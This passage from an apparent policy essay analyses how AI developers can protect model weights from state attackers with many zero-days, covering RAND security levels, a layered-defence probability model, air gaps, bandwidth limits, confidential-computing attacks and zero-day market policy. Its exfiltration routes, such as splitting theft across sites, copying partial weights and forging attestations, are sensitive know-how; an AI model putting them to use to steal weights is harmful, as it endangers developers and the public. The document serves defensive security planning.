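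Even a clear rise in zero-day use wouldn't prove that stockpiles were growing, because attackers may be using up exploits they expect to lose soon.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two explanations for the small rise. AI models may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or states and brokers may be finding them in large numbers without anyone noticing. He thinks undetected use is less likely. But his first explanation fits poorly with the defenders' results, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. It seems more likely that defenders had better access to the strongest models during these months. It is also plausible that states found some zero-days in secret, and Google's count would be a poor way to detect that.

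BI.ZONE reported the steady prices. According to CNews, the company thinks demand has held up because the AI tools it knew of in August couldn't produce a finished, working exploit, so attackers still had to pay specialists. Google's discovery of exploit_agent suggests that AI tools can now produce such exploits for some patched web applications.

A larger supply of exploits should lower their prices, and so should a shorter average life. Steady prices therefore suggest either that neither change had much effect on the criminal market by August, or that demand rose enough to offset them. A shorter exploit life also matters less to criminals who use up an exploit within weeks, as CL0P did, than to a spy agency. The prices governments pay would better test the half-day argument, but they are mostly secret.

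### Which software gains most?

Software gains most from AI bug-finding when its owner can scan the source code with a strong model, fix the flaws quickly and deliver the update automatically. Browsers meet all three conditions, as do many cloud services, where one repair protects every customer. Anthropic reported that users of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, partly because companies fixing their own code don't have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

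Some of the open-source flaws Anthropic has listed are directly relevant to protecting weights. A flaw in runc, a widely used container program, let a malicious container write files to the host computer. Another in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, could let someone inside one of them corrupt the host's memory. Patching either flaw removes a possible step in an attacker's route from an exposed application to a server that holds weights.

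AI scanning reaches some edge devices. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, released more than five times as many patches as usual in one update after Glasswing began. But smaller vendors may not have the staff to deal with so many findings. Edge and security appliances still accounted for 14 per cent of the flaws exploited in 2026, and in late September Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler appliances that attackers had already used.

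An AI developer's in-house tools may get no outside scrutiny, so the developer should probably scan them with its own models. Keeping their source code secret helps only until an intruder steals it, as the group behind BRICKSTORM did at other technology companies.

Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, expects developers eventually to build AI bug-finding into how they write software, which would make new code harder to exploit than ever. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), he also warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. The window could be fairly short for a browser that updates itself, but it could last for years on a firewall that its owner rarely updates, and it may never close on old equipment without a vendor.

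## What protects weights from an attacker who holds many zero-days?

The best protection is probably a few barriers that expose very little software, combined with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. An attacker with many zero-days can get through a long series of ordinary barriers, but can't use them to make a slow cable carry more data. These defences make research slower and more expensive, and experts disagree about how many are worth having.

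### Two zero-days or fifty

RAND argues that many common defences work against an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50. Monitoring software may catch an intruder who used both exploits to get in. An attacker with 50 may also have an exploit for the monitoring software, and can use it to switch the software off or feed it false information. A few barriers in a row also fail once the attacker has an exploit for each.

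RAND's benchmarks therefore call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely broken all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer fails. RAND didn't calculate these numbers, but a simple model can show what the extra layers might achieve.

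### How many layers would fifty exploits open?

Suppose a developer protects its weights with *k* layers of defense and an attacker holds *n* exploits. Each exploit can breach at most one layer, and it has the same probability *q* of working against any given layer.

A given layer stays closed if every exploit misses it, which has a probability of (1 − q)^n. The chance that two given layers both stay closed is (1 − 2q)^n, and so on. Adding and subtracting these overlapping cases gives the chance that the attacker opens every layer:

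P = Σ (−1)^j × C(k, j) × (1 − jq)^n, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* layers out of *k*. With two layers, two exploits and a *q* of 5 per cent, this comes to 1 − 2(0.95)² + (0.90)², or 0.5 per cent.

| Exploits held | Chance of fitting a given layer | Opens two layers | Opens four layers | Opens eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | Impossible | Impossible |
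| 10 | 5% | 15% | 2% | Less than 0.01% |
| 25 | 5% | 52% | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| 50 | 1% | 15% | 2% | 0.04% |

The model supports RAND's claim. In it, an attacker with two exploits can never get through four layers, while one with 50 gets through eight about half the time.

It also suggests that reducing the attack surface can matter more than adding layers. If the developer cuts each layer's exposure so that *q* falls from 5 to 1 per cent, 50 exploits open two layers 15 per cent of the time. That is much better protection than eight layers at 5 per cent. The attacker would need about 250 exploits to have the same chance against two layers as 50 gave them at 5 per cent.

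Nobody has measured *q*, and it surely differs between layers. In the model, the attacker also has a fixed set of exploits, but an OC5 operation can study the layers it hasn't breached and look for flaws in them. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied typically needed 22 days to turn a usable flaw into an exploit, so eight layers may only delay such an operation.

However, the model leaves out detection. If the developer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the attack at each layer, the attacker gets through two layers unnoticed 81 per cent of the time, but through eight only 43 per cent. Extra layers can therefore help even when the attacker has an exploit for every one, as long as the developer can respond before the weights are stolen.

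### When layers share a component

The model's most doubtful assumption is that an exploit opens only one layer. Suppose four layers, each with a *q* of 1 per cent, all depend on the same hypervisor, and each exploit also has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it. An attacker with 50 exploits has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through, compared with 2 per cent if the layers share nothing.

A login service that controls every layer creates the same problem, and so does emergency access. RAND's experts warned that some staff, such as those in operations or legal, may be able to get all the encryption keys in an emergency. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts can bypass several layers at once.

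Requiring two people to approve a change may give less protection than it appears to, because one exploit might work on both people's laptops. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore suggests waiting at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay prevents an attacker who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight, and it gives other staff time to notice the change.

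Using different suppliers reduces the number of shared flaws. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for stopping top-priority state operations, requires two encryption devices in a row on each link between buildings, each from a different supplier. But two suppliers can use the same underlying code, as the manufacturers affected by PixieFail did.

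### Reducing the attack surface

Reducing the attack surface means removing software, connections and features that an attacker could exploit. RAND cites security researcher Mark Dowd's argument that, against a persistent attacker, the exposed software is itself the weakness and any particular bug in it is "just a detail".

At SL3, even authorised staff would use the weights only through restricted interfaces or on an isolated network. A customer, for example, would send text and receive text. SL4 adds specialised hardware at the boundary that supports a few simple requests and can't run arbitrary code. The developer would also remove cameras, speakers and wireless equipment from machines that hold weights, and remove USB ports or seal them with epoxy.

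An interface with no bugs can still leak a model's weights. If it lets a researcher read one weight at a time, an attacker can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. RAND also warns against letting users choose any loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training, because a clever choice could reveal the weights.

Machine-learning software makes this defence difficult. Asked about zero-days in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's lead author called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and said that most firmware for graphics chips goes unaudited. Training tools also depend on enormous numbers of other software packages. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail the strict review it recommends at SL4, so a developer would have to secure them at great expense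 or write its own. Many debugging and interpretability tools also need full access to the weights.

Reducing the number of people with access helps too, because an attacker who takes over an employee's computer can usually do whatever that employee can. Nevo calculated that if 50 people can read the weights and each has a 98 per cent chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is only about 36 per cent (0.98 to the fiftieth power). Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, at most 50 people could work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies.

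This defence depends on the developer having found every route to the weights. A forgotten copy on an ordinary server would still have a large attack surface.

### Isolated weight storage

At SL4, the weights are on separate machines with only a few carefully controlled connections to the outside. At SL5, they are, for most purposes, on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. An attacker who breaks into the developer's VPN gateway then has no network path to the weights.

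Air gaps can still fail. Stuxnet crossed one, and Williams carried Trenchant's exploits out of another on a portable drive. Isolation works only if the developer can also trust its staff and suppliers and check everything that enters or leaves.

Serving customers is another problem, because a public service has to be online. RAND suggests developing a device similar to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses encryption keys without releasing them. The AI version would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for copying the weights out. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches, but the device still has to be developed.

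Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the problem by designing for models that a company uses internally, mainly to automate its research. They propose an air-gapped network containing more restricted areas called weight enclaves. All systems with direct access to the weights run inside these enclaves and can use only code that the developer has tested and signed. AI models carry out their experiments elsewhere on the network.

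Each enclave must fit in one facility, and large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media. These requirements could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The sites might instead exchange training updates once a day on physical media, though this idea is speculative.

### Hardware limits on output rate

A limit on output rate slows an attacker who has already got past every other defense. At 1 megabit a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 185 days. The limit has to be in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, because an attacker with enough zero-days might disable a software limit.

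RAND gives an example limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size a year at SL4. At SL5, it suggests that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave a completely isolated network. The next table shows how long a theft would take under these limits, and why RAND warns developers not to rely on the full size of the file.

| Output rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
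| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of 2 terabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |

A thief may not need an exact copy. Models can still work well when each weight is stored in only four bits, often a quarter of the original size. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only some of them. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size, so copying it out at a limit of 1 megabit a second may take less than three weeks.

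RAND's examples for SL3 show how easily an output limit can become too loose. One would keep total output from some research interfaces below 1 per cent of the model's size a year. Another would allow each researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. Together, the 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a 1-terabyte model. An attacker with many zero-days might well control several of those accounts.

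The limit should also cover all copies of the weights together. If a developer kept copies at 20 sites and let each send 1 megabit a second, an attacker who had broken into all of them could take a different part from each and have the full set in about nine days.

Experts argued heatedly over this defence. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are understandable. Each second, the 5 per cent limit allows a 2-terabyte model to send out about 25 kilobits, or roughly 500 words of plain text, which might be enough for a small research group but not for a popular public service.

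Thiergart and colleagues build their design around a physical limit on output. They suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer. They also say the defence works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs. Developers will need a different defence if small models become dangerous enough to protect.

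A long delay may matter less to some thieves than others. A company that wants the best model loses interest in a stolen one as better ones come out. Nevo is more worried about people who want to use a model to do serious harm, and an old model may be good enough for them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights while a computer is using them. The weights arrive encrypted, and a protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, decrypts them and runs the model. The chip can also produce an attestation, a digitally signed record of the code it is running. The developer's systems can check this record before releasing the decryption key.

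Confidential computing makes many zero-days much less useful. An attacker who controls the operating system or hypervisor can normally read the memory of every program on the machine. With confidential computing, they would see only encrypted data unless they could also exploit a flaw in the chip, its firmware or the approved code.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that developers should adopt confidential computing, although it wasn't ready for production use on AI chips in 2024. RAND said the protected environment must create the encryption key and never release it, and must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. It must also resist physical attacks, which the versions for graphics chips did not.

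That last gap became more serious in 2025, when academic researchers published attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack used a cheap circuit board placed between a processor and its memory to read or manipulate the data passing between them. With less than $1,000 of equipment, the TEE.fail team extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to fake the protection of NVIDIA's AI chips. On AMD machines, they took signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a protected virtual machine.

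All three attacks require physical access to a machine, so zero-days alone aren't enough, but the machine may not have to be the developer's. An attacker could buy a computer of the same type, extract its key, and try to get the developer's systems to send the decryption key for the weights to a fake protected environment. A developer can make this harder by accepting attestations only from machines it owns.

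Thiergart and colleagues found that important gaps remained in March 2026. Chipmakers still excluded physical attacks from their security promises. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the main processor's protected environment to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine both. Current chips also could not stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

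A research design called Ascend-CC addresses some of these problems. It doesn't require the developer to trust the main processor, and it checks the order in which the AI chip performs its tasks. Alternatively, a developer could allow only fixed bundles of operations that it has verified can't leak data, even in combination. This wouldn't require new chips, but it would make the software more complicated. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies need to ask chipmakers for them well in advance.

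### Memory-safe and formally verified code

Many exploits use memory errors, which let an attacker read or change parts of memory that should be off limits. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but not logic errors like the faulty login check behind the AI-assisted exploit that Google found in May 2026. Programmers can also turn off some of the checks in parts of a program. Anthropic's list of flaws includes a memory error in Firecracker, for instance, which Amazon wrote in Rust.

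Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, with roughly 10,000 lines of code. The software that trains and runs large models is far too big for this, so a developer would first have to make the code that guards the weights small enough to verify.

A proof also assumes that the specification is right and that the hardware behaves as described. Attacks such as Spectre exploit hardware behaviour that a software proof may not cover, so RAND's SL5 benchmark includes formal verification of key hardware components.

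### Searching for its own zero-days

A developer can also look for the flaws that attackers would use. To meet RAND's SL4 benchmark, it would need a security team of about 100 people, including many who can find important zero-days in widely used software. The team would also need to try repeatedly to steal the weights, by hand and with software designed to copy itself out of the protected area.

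In the layer model with *q* at 5 per cent, a search that removes half of an attacker's 50 exploits cuts the attacker's chance of opening four layers from 72 to 26 per cent. But finding half of the flaws in a product may not remove half of the attacker's exploits, because the developer and the attacker may find different flaws. A search is likely to work best on a small amount of code that the developer can study thoroughly.

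AI developers have an advantage because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. When they find a flaw in someone else's product, they may have to wait for the vendor to fix it, but in the meantime they can remove the product or block access to the affected feature.

### The dispute over SL4 and SL5

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only over the details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 is already enough to the belief that nothing seriously hinders an OC5 operation.

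Experts disagreed most about measures that would badly hurt productivity or company culture. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should be able to access the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which would protect the weights most.

The layer model suggests one reason experienced people could disagree so strongly. If each exploit had only a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting a layer, an attacker with 50 would get through two independent layers about 0.2 per cent of the time, and SL3 might be enough. If the layers shared a component, or if the attacker could find a new flaw whenever they needed one, even eight layers might fail. Public evidence doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and the people with the best information about state operations mostly can't publish it.

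The claim that SL3 is enough seems harder to defend. It holds only if a developer has almost no exploitable flaws in two layers, and states have repeatedly broken into organisations that take security seriously. The claim that nothing helps against OC5 is also overstated, because a physical output limit would still slow an attacker who had broken everything else.

### What AI developers say they defend against

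Anthropic has published fairly detailed security goals without promising protection from leading states. In May 2025, it introduced safeguards called ASL-3 for its more dangerous models, including measures to protect the weights from "non-state threat actors". These measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth, controls on the software that staff computers can run, and a requirement that two people authorise some actions.

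In its safety roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It adds that it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The goal is hard to test because most attackers aren't states. A company could stop nearly all attackers and still have little protection from an OC4 or OC5 operation.

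The roadmap also sets a July 2027 target for completing a strong majority of its listed security improvements, with new goals for data-centre and platform security. Anthropic has removed some details from the public version to limit what attackers can learn about its defences.

Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. According to its *Previous goals*, in February it proposed simulating a highly secure research environment on a very small scale. It also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, but that wasn't one of the two projects it had started by April. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

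By October Anthropic had built prototype environments for air-gapped work and was running tasks in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. This is progress, but Anthropic says it didn't focus on the physical security that such a system would need. The other project checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, which helps detect tampering but doesn't prevent theft.

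Google DeepMind has tied its recommendations more directly to RAND's levels. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These are recommendations for future capabilities, so they don't show how well Google protects its current weights.

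OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls for models with "High" capability. It described types of controls, such as defence in depth and access management, so it is hard to tell which of RAND's attackers they would stop.

### Designing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to prepare the slowest parts, such as buildings and chips, in advance so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to operate at that level all the time.

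The task force had about 40 people in May 2025, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. By March 2026 its technical side alone had about 100, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft standard's acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. But they also state that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and the listing doesn't commit any of these companies to following it.

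The draft leaves some of the hardest problems open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether any long-distance network link can withstand a leading state, even with several encryption devices. According to the draft, current methods also can't reliably detect malicious material hidden in data that a developer brings in from outside, and even an air-gapped network needs that data to train models.

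RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach that level.

Even if the work goes well, SL5 could arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That is at least a year before the task force expects SL5 to be available.

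## Would buying, disclosing or restricting zero-days make weights safer?

A single AI developer can do little about the supply of zero-days, but governments can try to shrink it. They could buy flaws and have vendors fix them, disclose the flaws in their own stockpiles, or restrict the trade. Each policy would mainly hinder attackers who get their exploits from other people, and would do little against a leading state with its own researchers.

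### Buying flaws to fix them

In his keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014, Dan Geer suggested that the US government openly offer ten times any competing bid for a flaw, then publish every flaw it bought. Geer was the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, but spoke only for himself. *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), a mailing-list post, reproduced the argument.

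Geer expected the high prices to attract more people to bug-finding. Publishing the flaws would let vendors fix them, which would make the same flaws useless in other countries' stockpiles. The United States therefore wouldn't need to know what its adversaries held. Some researchers would refuse to sell to Americans, but Geer thought they would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it first. He argued that the programme would cost less than the damage exploits cause, according to CIO (2014).

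The plan depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense, a question the security writer Bruce Schneier had asked a few months earlier. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the ways into a product that has six, but makes no noticeable difference to a product that has 6,000. Geer believed flaws were sparse enough for his plan to work.

Others doubted it. A reply to Geer on the same mailing list, *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, pointed out that Microsoft had run a bounty for Internet Explorer flaws for only 30 days, apparently because there were too many to buy. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find. It also quotes Schneier's answer that flaws are plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones still helps a lot. On that view, a buying programme could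 stop less skilled attackers without exhausting the supply.

Rediscovery rates offer a rough test of whether flaws are sparse or dense. If flaws were sparse, people searching the same product should keep finding the same ones. Ablon and Bogart found little overlap between the flaws people publish and those they keep secret, and concluded that flaws were either dense or very hard to find. Geer (2017), writing with the cryptographer Jon Callas, added a third possibility, that flaws might be sparse in any given piece of code but programmers write new code faster than researchers can search it.

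If a successful programme doubled the yearly risk that a secret flaw becomes public, the average time a flaw stays secret would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5. By the stock formula, an agency acquiring ten flaws a year would then hold 35 instead of 69. If each flaw has a 5 per cent chance of being useful against a particular AI developer, the chance that at least one is useful would fall only from 97 to 83 per cent.

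### What AI does to Geer's premise

AI bug-finding makes Geer's premise more plausible for some software. Anthropic reports more frequent rediscovery, which suggests that models searching popular code are starting to find the same flaws. A seller who holds out would then have less time to sell, as Geer predicted.

But there is little sign that flaws are running out overall. Disclosures and exploited zero-days both rose in 2026, according to Google figures reported by Help Net Security. This isn't conclusive, because attackers may have found those zero-days long before they used them. Geer himself warned that flaws in machine-written code might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction. His warning matters more now that AI tools can write software as well as search it for flaws.

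AI also changes what a buyer should pay for. Open-source maintainers already receive far more AI-found flaws than they can quickly fix. A government that bought thousands more and published them immediately would give attackers a list of flaws to exploit before they were patched. It would probably do more good by paying people to write and test patches. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts think the government has promised too much from Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

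Price is another difficulty. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security company AISLE, puts the top of the exploit market at $7 million to $9 million. At ten times those prices, $1 billion would buy only 11 to 14 exploits. If criminals' asking prices of $50,000 to $100,000 are a fair guide, the same sum would buy 1,000 to 2,000 exploits for corporate equipment, also at ten times the price. A programme meant to protect weights could therefore skip phones and concentrate on VPN gateways, hypervisors and container software.

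A promise to pay ten times any rival bid is also easy to abuse. A hostile government could offer $10 million for a flaw it didn't want, and the United States would have to pay $100 million. Schneier warned in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that a rich market gives programmers a reason to plant flaws in their employers' products and sell them. Fixed prices would solve the bidding problem, but planted flaws are harder to deal with because an investigator who traces one to its author may be unable to prove it was deliberate.

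Lim (2014), in *Black Hat keynote*, liked Geer's idea but asked why only the United States should do the buying. Allies could share the cost, but China's 2021 rules would probably still prevent researchers there from legally accepting a foreign government's offer, however high.

A smaller programme seems more promising. Geer and Callas suggested patching zero-days in abandoned products that are still widely used. They noted that old software can run out of flaws if nobody is adding new code, which could introduce more. Someone other than the original vendor might have to write the patches, and AI developers would benefit only if they or their suppliers still used such products.

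### Disclosing what governments already hold

A government can also tell vendors about flaws it has kept for its own hackers. Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, wrote in the 2014 discussion that stockpiling zero-days was "ultimately harmful to the Internet", and Geer agreed. Schneier objects that stockpiling gives agencies an interest in leaving everyone's software unpatched. The NSA could, for example, be keeping a flaw in a VPN gateway that protects American AI developers' networks. If a foreign agency found or stole it, the developers would have no patch.

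In 2016, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, formerly of the NSA and GCHQ respectively, argued for keeping flaws secret. In Geer and Callas's summary, the argument assumes that the most dangerous rivals don't limit their own use of flaws, and that the flaws threatening one country's software often differ from those threatening another's. Geer and Callas suspected that more than half the code each country relies on is unique to it. Telling vendors about flaws in software that only a rival uses would then be "an act of unilateral disarmament". This is hard to reconcile with Geer's earlier plan to publish everything.

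The benefit of disclosure therefore depends on how much the stockpiles overlap. Suppose the United States had 70 flaws and disclosed them all, and a rival had 69, including seven of the same ones. The rival would still have 62. If each flaw had a 5 per cent chance of being useful against an AI developer, the rival's chance of having at least one useful flaw would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent. The United States would have to replace its entire stockpile to keep spying in the same way.

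Supporters of disclosure can reply that this leaves out theft. EternalBlue did the most damage after it leaked from the NSA, and a Chinese group used its copy of EpMe for years. Thieves can't use a disclosed flaw for long if customers install the patch. Disclosure also protects a country's own software whether or not its rivals disclose the flaws they find.

Supporters of retaining zero-days argue that doing so can also help protect weights. An agency inside a foreign hacking group's network might learn that the group is planning to attack an AI developer, and could then warn the company. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, or whether the agency needed a zero-day to get in.

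The disagreement over rediscovery rates matters here too, but an average rate can't settle whether a government should disclose a particular flaw. A government has good reason to disclose a flaw in a common firewall if other people are likely to find it soon, but much less reason to disclose an obscure flaw in equipment that only its adversaries use. AI should shift more decisions towards disclosure, because flaws in heavily scanned software are losing their value as secrets.

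The American review process could also overlook AI developers. Under its charter, officials are supposed to consider how widely people use a product. Software that only a few companies use to manage training clusters would look unimportant by that measure, even if it protected some of the world's most valuable weights. The charter also includes the damage an attack could do, so officials could consider the value of the weights without changing the rules.

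### Could a government warn AI developers privately?

The US review board can already warn certain organisations without disclosing a flaw to the vendor. An agency could use this option to tell a few cleared security staff at an AI developer to remove a product, switch off a feature or watch for a particular kind of traffic. The developer would get some protection, and the agency could keep using the flaw elsewhere. No government appears to have said publicly that it does this for AI developers.

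Secrecy would be hard to maintain. As Miller found when he tried to sell exploits, an expert can work out where to look from even a short description. AI developers employ many experts and have models that can search the code. If 20 people knew about a warning and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent.

The developer's response might also reveal the secret. An intruder already in one company's network could notice that the company had suddenly disabled a feature on its VPN gateways. If several leading developers disabled that feature in the same week, a foreign agency would have a strong clue about which code to search.

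An agency could reveal less by recommending a broad precaution, such as keeping a whole class of devices away from the weights, without saying it knew of a flaw. It could also mix real warnings with routine advice. But vague advice may not persuade a company to interrupt an expensive training run. If it didn't, the agency would have to explain why the advice mattered or let the company ignore it.

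Privately warning a few AI companies would also be unfair to others who use the same gateway. A hospital would get no warning, and neither would the vendor. If attackers later used the flaw against the hospital, the government would have to explain why it had protected only those companies. A private warning is easiest to justify as a temporary measure while the vendor prepares a patch. Any danger serious enough to justify a long-term warning to every leading developer is also a good reason to fix the flaw.

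### Restricting the trade

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among 42 countries. In 2013, its members agreed to control exports of systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with some related technology. Researchers feared that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor, so in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure. Each country issues its own licences, and China isn't a member.

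Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address commercial hacking tools more broadly. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) asks governments to license exports only to a specific user for a lawful purpose, exclude irresponsible vendors from public contracts, and define a process for deciding what to do with the flaws they discover. It doesn't require them to report those flaws to the makers of the affected products. The code is voluntary, and twenty-seven countries now support it.

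Two less prominent parts of the code may matter more for weights. Governments agree to encourage developers of hacking tools to protect those tools from theft, and to reduce the risk that former government hackers will misuse their skills. The Trenchant case shows why both are needed, since the thief was a former intelligence officer.

In November 2026 the Pall Mall Process added guidelines for companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended the conference but only 14, including the United States, endorsed the text. The guidelines ask companies to check their customers and stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk. They also call for contracts that forbid unauthorised resale, according to Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*. Companies face no penalties for ignoring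 the guidelines. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research organisation, says there isn't a clear way to track what countries are doing to carry out the commitments.

American measures have more force. An executive order of March 2023 barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed serious security risks to the government or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. The order put pressure on vendors that wanted American customers. But it covered complete spyware products, so agencies could still buy individual exploits. The United States has also restricted exports to some vendors and imposed sanctions on brokers such as Operation Zero.

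### Sellers who moved or changed owners

These rules have changed how companies sell hacking tools, but they haven't clearly reduced supply. The spyware company Quadream founded a reseller, InReach, in 2017 to promote its product outside Israel and get around European export controls. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes this and a 2021 sale to Bangladesh through two intermediaries. It reports that the market includes more than 500 entities in over 40 countries.

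Brokers typically add 10 to 15 per cent to an exploit's price, according to the research Panagiotopoulos describes. On a $2 million exploit chain, that is $200,000 to $300,000, which a state can easily pay. The markup covers a broker's ordinary services as well as any help with avoiding controls, so the controls may add even less.

Some of the trade has moved to other countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* describes new centres of production in India, alongside established suppliers in Malaysia and Singapore, and attributes the spread partly to tighter rules in Europe and growing demand.

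Trade restrictions can hurt a spyware vendor without removing its products from the market, as happened with the Israeli company Candiru. The United States restricted exports to Candiru in 2021, and the company spent years lobbying to have the restrictions lifted. In April 2025 an American firm bought it for $30 million in a deal meant to "bypass US sanctions", according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Another vendor, Paragon, cut ties with its Italian customers after a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists. Its 2024 contract with the US immigration agency became active again in 2025.

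The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber mercenaries*, from a coalition of technology companies, concludes that efforts so far haven't slowed the market's growth. The market might have grown even faster without the rules, but nobody has a comparison that would show this.

Restrictions could still help by making advanced tools harder to get for governments that can't build their own. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools. But the Pall Mall Process doesn't cover tools that governments develop themselves, which leaves out much of what the strongest attackers use. The threat of losing an export licence also doesn't deter unlicensed sellers, such as an anonymous forum user selling a firewall exploit for $50,000.

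### Which attackers would the policies hinder?

The table gives a rough judgement for each of RAND's classes, assuming that governments carry out each policy reasonably well.

| Class | Buying and fixing flaws | Disclosing state stockpiles | Restricting sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Little effect, and some added risk if patches come late | Fewer leaked tools in future | Little effect |
| OC2 | More reason to sell a flaw than use it | Fewer leaked tools in future | Little effect |
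| OC3 | Fewer and more expensive exploits | Fewer leaked tools in future | Harder to buy from brokers, but little effect on forums |
| OC4 | A shorter life for some exploits | Loses the flaws that both states hold | Large effect only if the state depends on purchases |
| OC5 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

OC4 has the widest range because leading states get their exploits in different ways. Suppose two states each acquire ten flaws a year, and each flaw lasts 6.9 years on average. The first state buys two of its ten and the second buys eight, and each finds the rest itself. If restrictions stopped all their purchases, the first state's stockpile would eventually fall from 69 flaws to 55, and the second's from 69 to 14. If each flaw has a 5 per cent chance of working against a particular AI developer, the first state would still have a 94 per cent chance of holding at least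 one that works, and the second a 51 per cent chance. The second state could recover by hiring its own researchers, though training them might take years.
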